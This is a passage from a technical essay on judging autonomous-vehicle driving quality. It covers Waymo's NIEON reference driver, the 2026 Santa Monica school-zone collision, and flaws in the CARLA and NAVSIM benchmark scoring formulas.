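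If the model driver still hits something, a separate formula estimates the probability of a serious injury from the dynamics of the impact. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if that probability is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo set the lower threshold for children because its pedestrian injury curves did not account for age.

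Waymo's driving software goes through the same scenarios. To pass, it must do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injury events within each group of similar conflicts, such as vehicles cutting across its path. Good results in one group therefore cannot make up for bad results in another. The software can do worse than the model in individual scenarios, because Waymo considers it impractical to outperform it in every one.

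Kusano and colleagues support their choice of reference with earlier Waymo research that reconstructed real fatal collisions and put the NIEON driver in the position of the road user who had to respond. The model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk, which shows how much harm an attentive driver could avoid in those crashes. This result cannot establish that NIEON is better than a typical driver, because the sample excludes similar conflicts in which the real driver reacted well and nobody died.

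### When developers build the reference

A company that designs both the car and the reference driver it is tested against can influence the result. Waymo sets how strict the test is by changing the intercept, which is much like choosing a faster or slower group of humans. It also selects the scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the model need expert judgement. Other companies are in the same position. Car manufacturers developed one of the models in Regulation 157, and Mobileye proposed RSS.

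Waymo defends NIEON by arguing that it is better than any real human driver. Everyone who drives sometimes looks away, to adjust the controls or reach for something, so no real driver always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo also uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the model driver react faster and harder to match where injuries are likely to be worse. The company says it tightens its targets over time.

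Waymo also tests whether each group of scenarios can distinguish a model driver that reacts quickly from one that reacts slowly. It runs the model at several response times, and if the slower versions do not fail significantly more often, it adds scenarios to the group. The test does not use results from Waymo's own software, so the company cannot use it to pick scenarios that its cars handle well.

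These are reasonable answers to the suspicion that the reference driver is too slow. A regulator could test them by choosing its own intercept and running the comparison on scenarios Waymo had not seen. They do not answer the objection that the model driver appears only after the danger has started. A collision near a school in January 2026 shows why that matters.

### The Santa Monica collision

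At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty car then turned left and drove north along 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

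A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car's lane. She went round the front of the car and ran across the road, passing behind a large SUV stopped ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to pull over.

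Accounts of the scene differ. NHTSA wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB describes the SUV as part of the queue. Police said the child crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

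The car was within the 25 mph speed limit where it hit her. It had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB's account does not include the car's speed in the 15 mph zone.

Waymo published its own comparison, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), five days after the collision. The company said the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

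The difference in speed would matter a great deal to the child, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the Waymo car began braking about 3.2 m before the point of impact and the modelled human about 1.2 m before it. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2 m between those points in roughly a quarter of a second, and a computer could plausibly respond that much sooner than a person. The Robot Report noted that Waymo had not released a video, so outsiders have had little means of checking this.

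Local opinion on the collision split along the two standards. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner, a parent and street-safety advocate, who argued that distracted and speeding human drivers are the greater danger to children and that more Waymo cars would help. The Teamsters union called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

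On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. The agency is also examining how the car responded after the impact. It asked Waymo how it maps school zones and chooses speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but leaves the answers blank. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

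### Avoiding a conflict and reacting to one

Waymo compared how quickly its car and a human driver would brake once the child appeared, while NHTSA is asking about the seconds before that. A human in the "same situation" presumably starts at 17 mph, because that was the car's speed, so the comparison takes the approach speed as given.

A rough calculation with Waymo's figures shows how much depends on that speed. When a car brakes steadily over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount:

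(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − k

For the Waymo car, k is 17² − 6², or 253. For the modelled human, who braked later, it is 17² − 14², or 93. The table uses these values to estimate the impact speed if each had approached more slowly but started braking at the same point on the road as before.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, braking as early as the Waymo car | Impact speed, braking as late as the modelled human |
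|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | No impact | 3 mph |

If the Waymo car had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit on the stretch of road it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching the child. A human with the slower response, approaching at 10 mph, would have done better than the Waymo car did. The real impact speeds would probably have been even lower, because a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act. The child had also come from the car's left and was near its right headlight when the car hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

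These are estimates from rounded speeds, and they do not prove that a careful driver would have chosen 10 mph. The Waymo car was already 8 mph below the limit, which some people would call cautious. But it had just dropped off a passenger at the school, and children and a crossing guard were nearby. According to Changing Lanes, self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver slows down in such a place before any child runs out.

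The difficulty of judging a driver predates automation. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate it with the first recorded fatal car crash in the United States, in which a car killed Henry Bliss as he got off a New York streetcar in 1899. The city had no traffic code until 1903, and the driver may have been unable to stop once Bliss stepped out. But the driver could arguably have expected passengers to get off and slowed down before he reached the streetcar. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and he was acquitted.

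Azadeh Dinparastdjadid, a senior research scientist at Waymo, said in an interview that a safe system needs both conflict avoidance and collision avoidance (Iggulden, 2024, *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo Conference interview*). Conflict avoidance means driving defensively enough to stay out of dangerous situations. Collision avoidance means reacting well once one has begun. Kusano and colleagues limit their method to collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start, and present it as one of several methods Waymo uses to decide whether software is ready.

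NIEON is therefore a sound reference for judging how a car reacts, which is a narrower question than the one Waymo's post seemed to answer. A policy could match NIEON in every scenario and still approach schools too fast, because the test begins after the car has chosen its speed. Waymo has developed other reference models, called Surprise and the Field of Safe Motion, but its post about Santa Monica compared only the reaction.

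### Can a careful driver be specified in advance?

If the comparison starts earlier, someone has to specify how a careful driver would have approached. Changing Lanes presents the stricter standard sympathetically but identifies serious difficulties with it. Two good professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without anyone considering either of them wrong. Courts deal with this by reconstructing the scene afterwards, but a developer has to instruct the car beforehand. After a crash it is always possible to say that the car should have gone more slowly, so a standard applied in that way would find every vehicle at fault.

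The objection is weaker in the Santa Monica case because the warning signs were visible before the child ran out. Changing Lanes also cites aviation and medicine, where professional bodies judge pilots and doctors by agreed standards without treating every bad outcome as a mistake. Automated driving could develop similar standards but has not yet done so.

A stricter standard might also make robotaxis less useful. If a company has to justify its car's speed after every serious incident, its explanations may gradually become rules and then grounds for lawsuits. The safest commercial choice would be to avoid schools and busy streets altogether and leave those trips to human drivers. Delay would also have the same drawback as suspending service in Austin, because people would drive more trips themselves, some of them while tired or drunk.

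Changing Lanes answers the last point by saying that a fleet held to the higher standard would also replace drunk drivers, while taking more care around children. That is true once such a fleet exists, but it does not prevent the harm done while waiting for one. The objection about delay is weaker still if a developer can meet the standard with a simple change, and driving a few miles an hour slower past a school at drop-off time seems to be one.

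The essay proposes firm requirements for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during school hours and active roadworks. These would give engineers a definite standard to build to in the most dangerous places. The boundaries would still need to be drawn carefully, because the Santa Monica collision happened just outside the zone with the lowest speed limit. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would state beforehand that a bad outcome does not automatically mean fault.

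### What drivers do, ought to do and could do

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, who are Waymo staff and university researchers, propose a broader account of good driving that they call "drivership". They define it by how well driving matches society's expectations, which they divide into three kinds. Empirical expectations are beliefs, based on experience, about what drivers will do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what drivers ought to do. "Furtherance" expectations concern what drivers could do to improve the roads for everyone.

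What people expect drivers to do can differ from what they believe drivers ought to do. After a minor collision on a motorway, for example, people may expect the other driver to flee but believe that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. It could be safer for both to stop after leaving at the next exit, because this would reduce the chance of a second crash. If enough drivers came to see this as a duty, it would become a normative expectation too. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* gives the simpler example of drunk driving. People know that some drivers are drunk but still believe that drivers ought to be sober.

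Drivership is based on what people ought to do, within the limits of what is physically possible. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate these limits with stopping distances. An average car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph, and the shortest recorded distance they cite is 86 feet. Nobody could reasonably expect a car to stop in 75 feet, but 125 feet is achievable.

The framework also covers behaviour that matters to other people but carries no clear risk of injury. Moving into a gap in a way that feels like cutting someone off may be rude in one city and normal in another. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues rank safety above manners, so safe driving can count as good even if it is discourteous, but unsafe driving never can. A careful driver would also be polite, but rudeness alone is not a deviation from safe driving, so it is not adverse behaviour. The distinction can be unclear in traffic.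 A robotaxi that blocks a narrow street while a passenger gets out is only annoying at first, but it becomes a safety problem if an impatient driver behind it pulls into the oncoming lane.

The framework defines terms, but most of the measurement remains to be done. That includes finding out what society expects, and on some questions people disagree. For example, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a survey on hands-free phone calls while driving, in which 19% of respondents thought the calls were dangerous and 42% supported a ban.

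### Speeding, custom and competence

Speeding separates the average driver from the competent one more clearly than most habits, because it is both common and illegal. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use it as an example of a gap between what people do and what they ought to do, which is to drive at a safe speed, "anchored by the posted limit". Crashes involving speeding killed about 12,000 people in the United States in 2022.

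The definition of drivership covers only strong and stable norms that a majority of people follow. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, keeping to it may not qualify as such a norm, although the paper lists speeding as an example of what drivers ought not to do. A developer could then argue that a car that keeps up with speeding traffic is meeting expectations. Imitation learning could produce the same behaviour unintentionally if the recorded drivers speed.

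Common driving practice is a poor excuse for speeding in a school zone. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, received on 23 September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones while the automated system is in control. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. On 9 October the agency began evaluating the petition, which concerns about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles from the 2026 model year. The agency lists no crashes or injuries.

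The claim remains an allegation. When NHTSA opened the evaluation, it had not decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three videos could show that some cars exceeded the limit, but not how often the fleet does so.

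Suppose that a school zone has a limit of 15 mph, that most people drive through it at 22 mph, and that a robotaxi does 20 mph. The robotaxi is slightly cautious compared with the average driver, but too fast compared with a careful and competent one, and it needs nearly 1.8 times the braking distance that it would need at the limit. Matching the speed of traffic on a motorway arguably spares other drivers the need to overtake, but it has no such benefit for children crossing the road to school.

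If the petitioner is right, NHTSA can establish the infraction by comparing the car's speed with the posted limit, without using a reference driver. It cannot do this for the Santa Monica collision, in which the Waymo car hit the child, because 17 mph was legal there.

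## Benchmark scores that combine rules, crashes and progress

Researchers test new driving policies too often for a person to review every drive, so they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving situations with software that scores the results. The software may check for infractions, collisions, reduced safety margins or differences from a recorded human drive. It usually also measures progress, so that a car cannot score well by staying parked, and combines the results into one score. Traffic law does not specify how to weigh broken rules against progress, so the benchmark's designers have to decide.

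### The driving score

CARLA, the simulator in which Sisask and colleagues tested their policy, has a public leaderboard where policies drive set routes in closed loop. Its main measure is the driving score, calculated for each route and then averaged:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1, and version 2.0 of the leaderboard multiplies it by a factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists the factors.

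| Event | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Staying blocked in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 |
| Driving more slowly than nearby traffic | As low as 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

The score combines a rule test with an outcome test but has no margin test, so a car that misses a pedestrian by centimetres is not penalised. It penalises driving too slowly but not exceeding the speed limit. It also does not distinguish collisions the car caused from those caused by others.

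Because the factors multiply, a few infractions on a long route can reduce a score to almost nothing. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three runs that each cover 90% of a route. The run with no red-light violations scores 90, the run with one scores 90 × 0.7 = 63, and the run with two scores 44.1. The leaderboard's routes were 7 to 10 km long and full of difficult situations, and entrants were scoring below 10 out of 100, which made it hard to tell them apart.

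Bench2Drive uses the same simulator but replaces the long routes with 220 short ones of about 150 m. Each route contains one situation, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and each of the 44 kinds of situation has five routes. Jia and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of routes that a policy finishes in time without an infraction.

The two measures can give very different results. In the original tests, a version of the policy TCP and a larger policy, UniAD, had similar driving scores of 36.8 and 37.7, but TCP completed 26.8% of the routes without an infraction and UniAD only 9.5%.

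### Slow driving against a pedestrian collision

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the factors by which the CARLA version 2 protocol multiplies a policy's score: 0.70 for driving too slowly and 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A policy that hit a pedestrian and finished the route would score 50 out of 100, while one that hurt nobody but was penalised twice for driving too slowly would score 49 (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

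Under CARLA's official criteria, this can happen, but only in the worst case. The software compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles each time the car completes a quarter of the route, and the penalty factor falls to 0.70 only if the difference is large. With a factor of 0.85 in two quarters, the slow car would score 72. A car that received the full penalty in all four quarters would score 100 × 0.7⁴, or 24, which is lower than the 25 for hitting two pedestrians.

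A benchmark needs some penalty for slowness, since a policy that barely moves can avoid most collisions and still be useless. But the multiplied factors put slowness and injury on the same scale, so enough slow driving can outweigh an injury. Jia and colleagues found that the driving score's heavy punishments encourage over-cautious driving. The slow-driving penalty encourages faster driving, so a developer who tunes a policy to the score has to balance these effects.

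In March 2025 CARLA changed the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives each event a coefficient and adds the coefficients up:

infraction penalty = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of coefficients)

A pedestrian collision has a coefficient of 1.0, so it still halves the score. Slow driving has a coefficient of up to 0.4. Two full penalties for slow driving multiply the score by 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, so the slow car now scores higher than a car that hit a pedestrian. A third full penalty lowers the multiplier to 0.45, and the slow car again scores lower.

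CARLA instead made the change because entrants had discovered that they could score higher by ending a run early than by finishing the route, as it explained when it announced the new version. The table shows how a policy that runs one red light in every fifth of the route would score if it ended its run after one fifth, two fifths and so on, using the new coefficient of 0.4 for a red light.

| Share of route driven | Red lights run | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
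|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 40% | 2 | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| 60% | 3 | 20.6 | 27.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 16.8 | 33.3 |

This policy scored highest under the old formula if it stopped after 60% of the route, whereas its score under the new formula keeps rising if it continues. Its driving is equally bad in both columns.

According to Wang and colleagues, the Bench2Drive protocol moves speed into a separate efficiency figure and relaxes the time limit. The Hydra-NeXt policy scores 65.9 under the CARLA version 2 protocol and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's, so published driving scores are comparable only if they were produced under the same protocol.

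### Scoring a four-second plan

Closed-loop tests take hours of computing for each policy. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, is much faster because the policy plans only once per scene. The policy receives sensor data and the car's speed, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. Software then simulates how a car would follow that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the resulting scores agree better with closed-loop results than distance from the recorded path does.

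The original score is the predictive driver model score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) ÷ 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable area compliance, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each term lies between 0 and 1. The second version of the benchmark uses the extended score, EPDMS, which replaces the comfort term with two others and adds three checks on rules:

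EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) ÷ 16

The table follows the definitions that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code WAM*, give for the current version.

| Term | Role | How a path loses points |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Multiplies | 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for one with an object |
| Drivable area (DAC) | Multiplies | 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area |
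| Driving direction (DDC) | Multiplies | 0.5 for travelling 2 to 6 m in an oncoming lane within one second, 0 for 6 m or more |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | Multiplies | 0 for entering an area that a red light closes |
| Progress (EP) | Weight 5 | Falls in proportion to the distance covered, compared with a rule-based planner |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Weight 5 | 0 if the car would soon hit something on its present course |
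| Lane keeping (LK) | Weight 2 | 0 for being more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for 2 s, outside junctions |
| History comfort (HC) | Weight 2 | 0 if the plan, joined to the car's recorded past motion, is too jerky |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Weight 2 | 0 if the plan differs too abruptly from the one made a moment earlier |

The extended score therefore contains a rule test, an outcome test and a margin test. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes a planner trained on these terms. It points out that the averaged terms allow trade-offs between goals, while a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero.

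Under that structure, a path that touches the pavement with one corner of the car scores 0, the same as a path that hits a pedestrian. If the only way to miss the pedestrian is to put a wheel on the pavement, doing so does not raise the score. A rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed would easily rank the two paths.

Among the averaged terms, failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score as much as making no progress at all. A path with either fault that is otherwise perfect scores 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. None of the nine terms measures compliance with the speed limit, so a robotaxi doing 20 mph in a 15 mph school zone would lose no points directly for speeding.

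### Which collisions count

NAVSIM counts a collision as the policy's fault if the car runs into something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if something hits its side while the car is in a junction or straddling lanes. The policy is not at fault if the car is hit from behind, or from the side while keeping to one lane.

This exemption is necessary because the recorded traffic cannot react. Suppose the recorded human drove through a junction at 40 km/h and the policy sensibly slows to 30. The car behind still follows its recorded path at 40, so it may hit the policy's car from behind in the simulation, where a real driver would have braked. Counting such collisions would penalise policies for driving more cautiously than the human.

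The exemption also leaves out some crashes that are the car's fault. The car in ISO's example that brakes for a road sign would lose points for progress and perhaps comfort, but its collision term would stay at 1 if another car then hit it from behind. Conversely, if another car cuts in and leaves no time to brake, the policy is at fault if the front of its car makes contact. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the same policy would be blameless if it had made the proper response. Assigning fault by where the cars touch is easy to automate over thousands of scenes, but it is a rough substitute for finding out who caused the crash.

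### Passing a stopped car

Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead, with room to pass it. One path goes round the car and covers 90% of the distance that the rule-based planner would cover. It is off the lane centre for more than two seconds, so its lane-keeping term is 0. The other path stays in the lane behind the car and covers 65% of the planner's distance. Both paths get full marks on every other term.

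passing: (5 × 0.90 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 13.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.84

staying: (5 × 0.65 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 14.25 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.89

The autonomous vehicle scores higher by staying behind the stopped car, though most drivers would go round. Passing counts as a lane-keeping failure, which loses 2 of the 16 points. It would raise the total score only if it increased the progress term by more than 0.40, and here the increase would be 0.25.

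The penalty is larger if passing takes the car into the oncoming lane. At 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h, a car covers 6 m in a second, which reduces the driving-direction term, and therefore the whole score, to 0. At 4 m/s the score is halved. The penalty is the same even if the oncoming lane is empty, so the formula on its own makes no exception for justified violations.

### The human filter

NAVSIM's remedy is to compare the policy with the person who drove the recorded car. If the human scored 0 on a term, the software sets the policy's score on that term to 1:

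filtered term = 1, if the human scored 0 on it

filtered term = the policy's own score, otherwise

In the example, if the human driver had also gone round the stopped car, they would have failed lane keeping. The filter would then raise the passing path's score from 0.84 to 15.5 ÷ 16, or 0.97, above the 0.89 for staying. Documentation from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, shows that the filter covers every term except extended comfort. It applies only when the human scores zero on a term, so a human score of 0.5 for a short stretch in the oncoming lane would not trigger it.

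The case for the filter is that many apparent violations are false alarms. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the human drivers in NAVSIM, who were trained operators. In the test recordings, they averaged 0.97 for traffic lights and 0.87 for lane keeping. Trained drivers are unlikely to have run a red light in 3% of four-second scenes. Many of those failures more plausibly come from errors in the map or in the recorded state of the lights, and a policy should not lose its whole score because of such errors. The lane-keeping failures include sensible moves around obstacles, which a fixed limit of half a metre wrongly counts as violations.

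The objection to the filter is that a policy loses no marks for any fault the human shared, however serious either fault was. If the human crossed the line a fifth of a second after the light turned red, a policy that crosses three seconds later also gets full marks for traffic lights. If the human clipped a kerb, the policy can drive along the pavement in that scene without a drivable-area penalty. This is a weaker standard than the careful and competent driver in British law, because the recorded driver's mistakes become permissible.

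Both arguments are sound, and the filter is better than no filter for comparing policies on large numbers of scenes. But it ignores a policy's violation either completely or not at all. For terms that measure a distance, the software could instead ignore the violation only up to the size of the human's own. For a red light, someone would have to check whether the light was actually red.

### How a blind policy beat the human

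The filter can also spread a technical error. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately useless policy that drives straight ahead and receives its own speed but no information about other road users. Over the full test set of 12,146 scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100 on EPDMS, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human path.

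The immediate cause was numerical instability in the step that estimates speeds from the planned positions. It occurred with the software versions in NAVSIM's public instructions, on the type of computer Wei and colleagues used, and it put the simulated car far off the road. Half of the blind policy's paths ended more than 68 km from where they should have been, in scenes that last four seconds. The human path went through the same calculation and also left the road, typically by 7 km. The software therefore marked the human as failing the checks on drivable area, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, and the filter cancelled those penalties for every policy.

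When Wei and colleagues bypassed the unstable step, the human path scored 88.9 and the blind policy 13.3. In a smaller test on 450 scenes, they replaced only the faulty calculation and left the filter on, and the blind policy again came last. The filter therefore did not cause the error, but it did hide it, because a car several kilometres off the road would otherwise have scored zero. In a two-stage version of the benchmark, whose second stage has no recorded human and therefore no filter, the same fault reduced another planner's score from 41.7 to 0.0, which made the fault easy to notice.

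The finding applies to particular combinations of software and hardware, and it does not mean that published NAVSIM scores are generally wrong. Wei and colleagues recommend that teams publish their software versions, report how often the filter overrides a failure, and run a blind policy as a check. This check is easy to run, and if a score ranks a blind policy above a careful human, it is not measuring attention to other people.

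### Do people agree with the score?

Song and colleagues found that trained human drivers had an average EPDMS of 0.92 on the training recordings and 0.90 on the test recordings, though they should score close to 1 if the metric measured good driving perfectly. They had near-perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and lost points mainly on progress, lane keeping and extended comfort. These figures appear to leave out the human filter, because it would have cancelled all the drivers' lane-keeping failures.

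To find out whether the score or the drivers were at fault, Song and colleagues paired the human's path with an artificial alternative for the same scene. In one group of pairs, one path kept its lane better and the other made more progress, as in the example of the stopped car. In the other group, the paths differed only in progress, and the human was always slower. An annotator then chose the better path in each pair of the test set.

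| Type of pair | Pairs | Human path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (92%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60%) |

The first result supports the complaint about fixed lane limits. The annotator's choices were more mixed in the second group, so a slow human driver was sometimes sensibly cautious and sometimes needlessly slow. EPDMS always scores the faster path higher when nothing else differs, so it could match the annotator's choice in only 199 of those 503 pairs. Across both groups it matched 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Song and colleagues picked scenes in which they expected the score to go wrong, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

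They also trained a judge, a vision-language model that chooses between two paths using camera images and an overhead map. Its choices matched the annotator's in 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for GPT-5 without special training. Always choosing the human path would have scored slightly higher than the judge, matching the annotator in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. The judge was not told which path was the human's, but in the first group its training labels always favoured the human, so it may have learned to recognise human-looking paths instead of assessing the situation. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, the judge chose the same path only 82% of the time.

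The test labels are another weakness. The paper's main author chose the better path in every pair, and the team discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. In the rulebook study by Chang and colleagues, individual annotators sometimes disagreed with the group, so one person's choices may not reflect how people in general think a car should drive.

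People can also score several paths for each scene in advance, as in the rater feedback score that Waymo used in a 2025 competition for driving policies. Expert raters supply three reference paths with different scores, and software scores the policy's plan according to the closest one. The method allows for more than one good answer, and a rater can mark down a human mistake that the filter would excuse. Song and colleagues object that it is expensive and that Waymo published no rubric, so the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. The designers must also decide how to score a plan that resembles none of the three paths.

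### Does a good score predict good driving?

A benchmark that disagrees with human preferences can still be useful if policies that score well on it also drive well. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight policies that other teams had tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the policies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

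| NAVSIM measure | Range among the eight policies | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 83.4–93.5 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 78.7–91.3 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 91.9–99.0 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 92.9–97.2 | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 97.8–99.5 | 0.45 |

NAVSIM's overall score predicted closed-loop results well. The older measure, distance from the recorded path, had a correlation of −0.36 with those results across seven policies, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports the claim that NAVSIM improves on the older measure.

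Progress predicted the driving score better than avoiding collisions did. One reason is a ceiling effect in the collision scores. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, so small chance differences can change their order, while their progress scores spanned more than 12 points. Another reason is that the driving score multiplies everything by the distance completed, so it rewards progress by design.

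With only eight policies, the study also cannot show that progress is a better predictor than collisions. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation and 0.3 to 0.97 for the progress correlation. Without one policy, SafeDrive, the published figures give a collision correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.45. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but came only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues also note that the policies differ in sensors and training data, and that repeated runs of one policy can differ by about five points.

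Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation fits poorly with their data because the driving scores in this comparison come from the Bench2Drive protocol, which excludes those penalties. Excessive caution could still have hurt SafeDrive by leaving it stuck behind traffic, but they did not test this.

Policies with collision scores close to 100 can still differ widely in how often they crash. A score of 97.8 means that the policy lost 2.2 points per 100 four-second scenes, or about one at-fault collision with a road user every three minutes. A score of 99.5 means about one every 13 minutes, so the first policy crashed more than four times as often as the second. These are not real crash rates, because the scenes are harder than average and the recorded traffic does not brake.

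Newer policies score even closer to the maximum. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) reported 93.8 on PDMS and 90.9 on EPDMS, and Chen and colleagues reached 93.6 and 92.1 with their own system. Both EPDMS scores are above the human average that Song and colleagues found, but the comparison is unfair to the humans if their scores were calculated without the filter. Chen and colleagues' system scored only 50.6 on NAVHARD, the two-stage version, which uses difficult scenes and also makes the policy plan from positions the human never occupied. That test is closer to the recovery problem that imitation learning handles badly, and it leaves much more room to distinguish between policies.

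### Training on the score

Developers now use the benchmark's scoring terms to train policies as well as to test them. In *FlowR2A*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 possible paths through the NAVSIM simulator for every training scene and taught their model which kinds of path earn which scores. At test time, they ask the model for a path with a high score. The model reached 92.8 on PDMS.

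They found that high-scoring paths often lie close to the boundary of what is allowed. This is because most of the safety terms are pass or fail, so a path gains nothing from extra room once it has passed, while every further metre can raise the progress term until it reaches its maximum. In their first attempts, asking the model for higher scores made its driving worse, because it sacrificed safety limits for progress. They corrected this by giving the model more detailed information about when each limit was reached during the path.

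The simulator has the exact position of every road user and kerb, so a path that clears the limit by a few centimetres passes. A car on the road must estimate those positions from its sensors, and an error of that size could take it past the limit.

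## Detecting deviation while the vehicle drives

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the policy as it drives. Unlike benchmark scoring software, it must raise an alarm before the outcome is known. It uses the camera images, the car's speed, the planned path and sometimes the policy's internal signals.

### Unfamiliar, unusual and dangerous

An unfamiliar input, which engineers call out-of-distribution, is a scene unlike the training data. An unusual action is one that the policy, or drivers in general, rarely take. A dangerous action makes a crash likely or leaves too little room to avoid one. Researchers use "anomaly detection" to mean searching for either unfamiliar inputs or unusual actions, but finding one does not establish that the driving is dangerous.

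| Situation | Unfamiliar input | Unusual action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car follows its lane slowly through snow, which its training data lacked | Yes | No | No |
| The car brakes hard, with nobody behind it, because the car ahead has stopped suddenly | No | Yes | No |
| The car holds its speed towards a stationary car on a clear day | No | No | Yes |

Each situation has one of the properties without the other two, so none of them implies another.

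The last row describes a common fault. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on scenes that contained a hazard, usually a stationary car ahead. Even with clean camera images, the model planned a path into the hazard in 16.1% of scenes, while the recorded human drivers hit nothing. The model had planned to continue at its current speed, and the first contact typically came 4.5 seconds into the plan. The test was open-loop, so it cannot show whether a later plan would have corrected the error. A monitor that looked only for strange images or manoeuvres probably would not have raised an alarm.

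Perception software can also fail in ordinary scenes. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) used different methods to train two models on the same perception task, then looked for places where they disagreed. These disagreements exposed failures, most often in seemingly normal situations.

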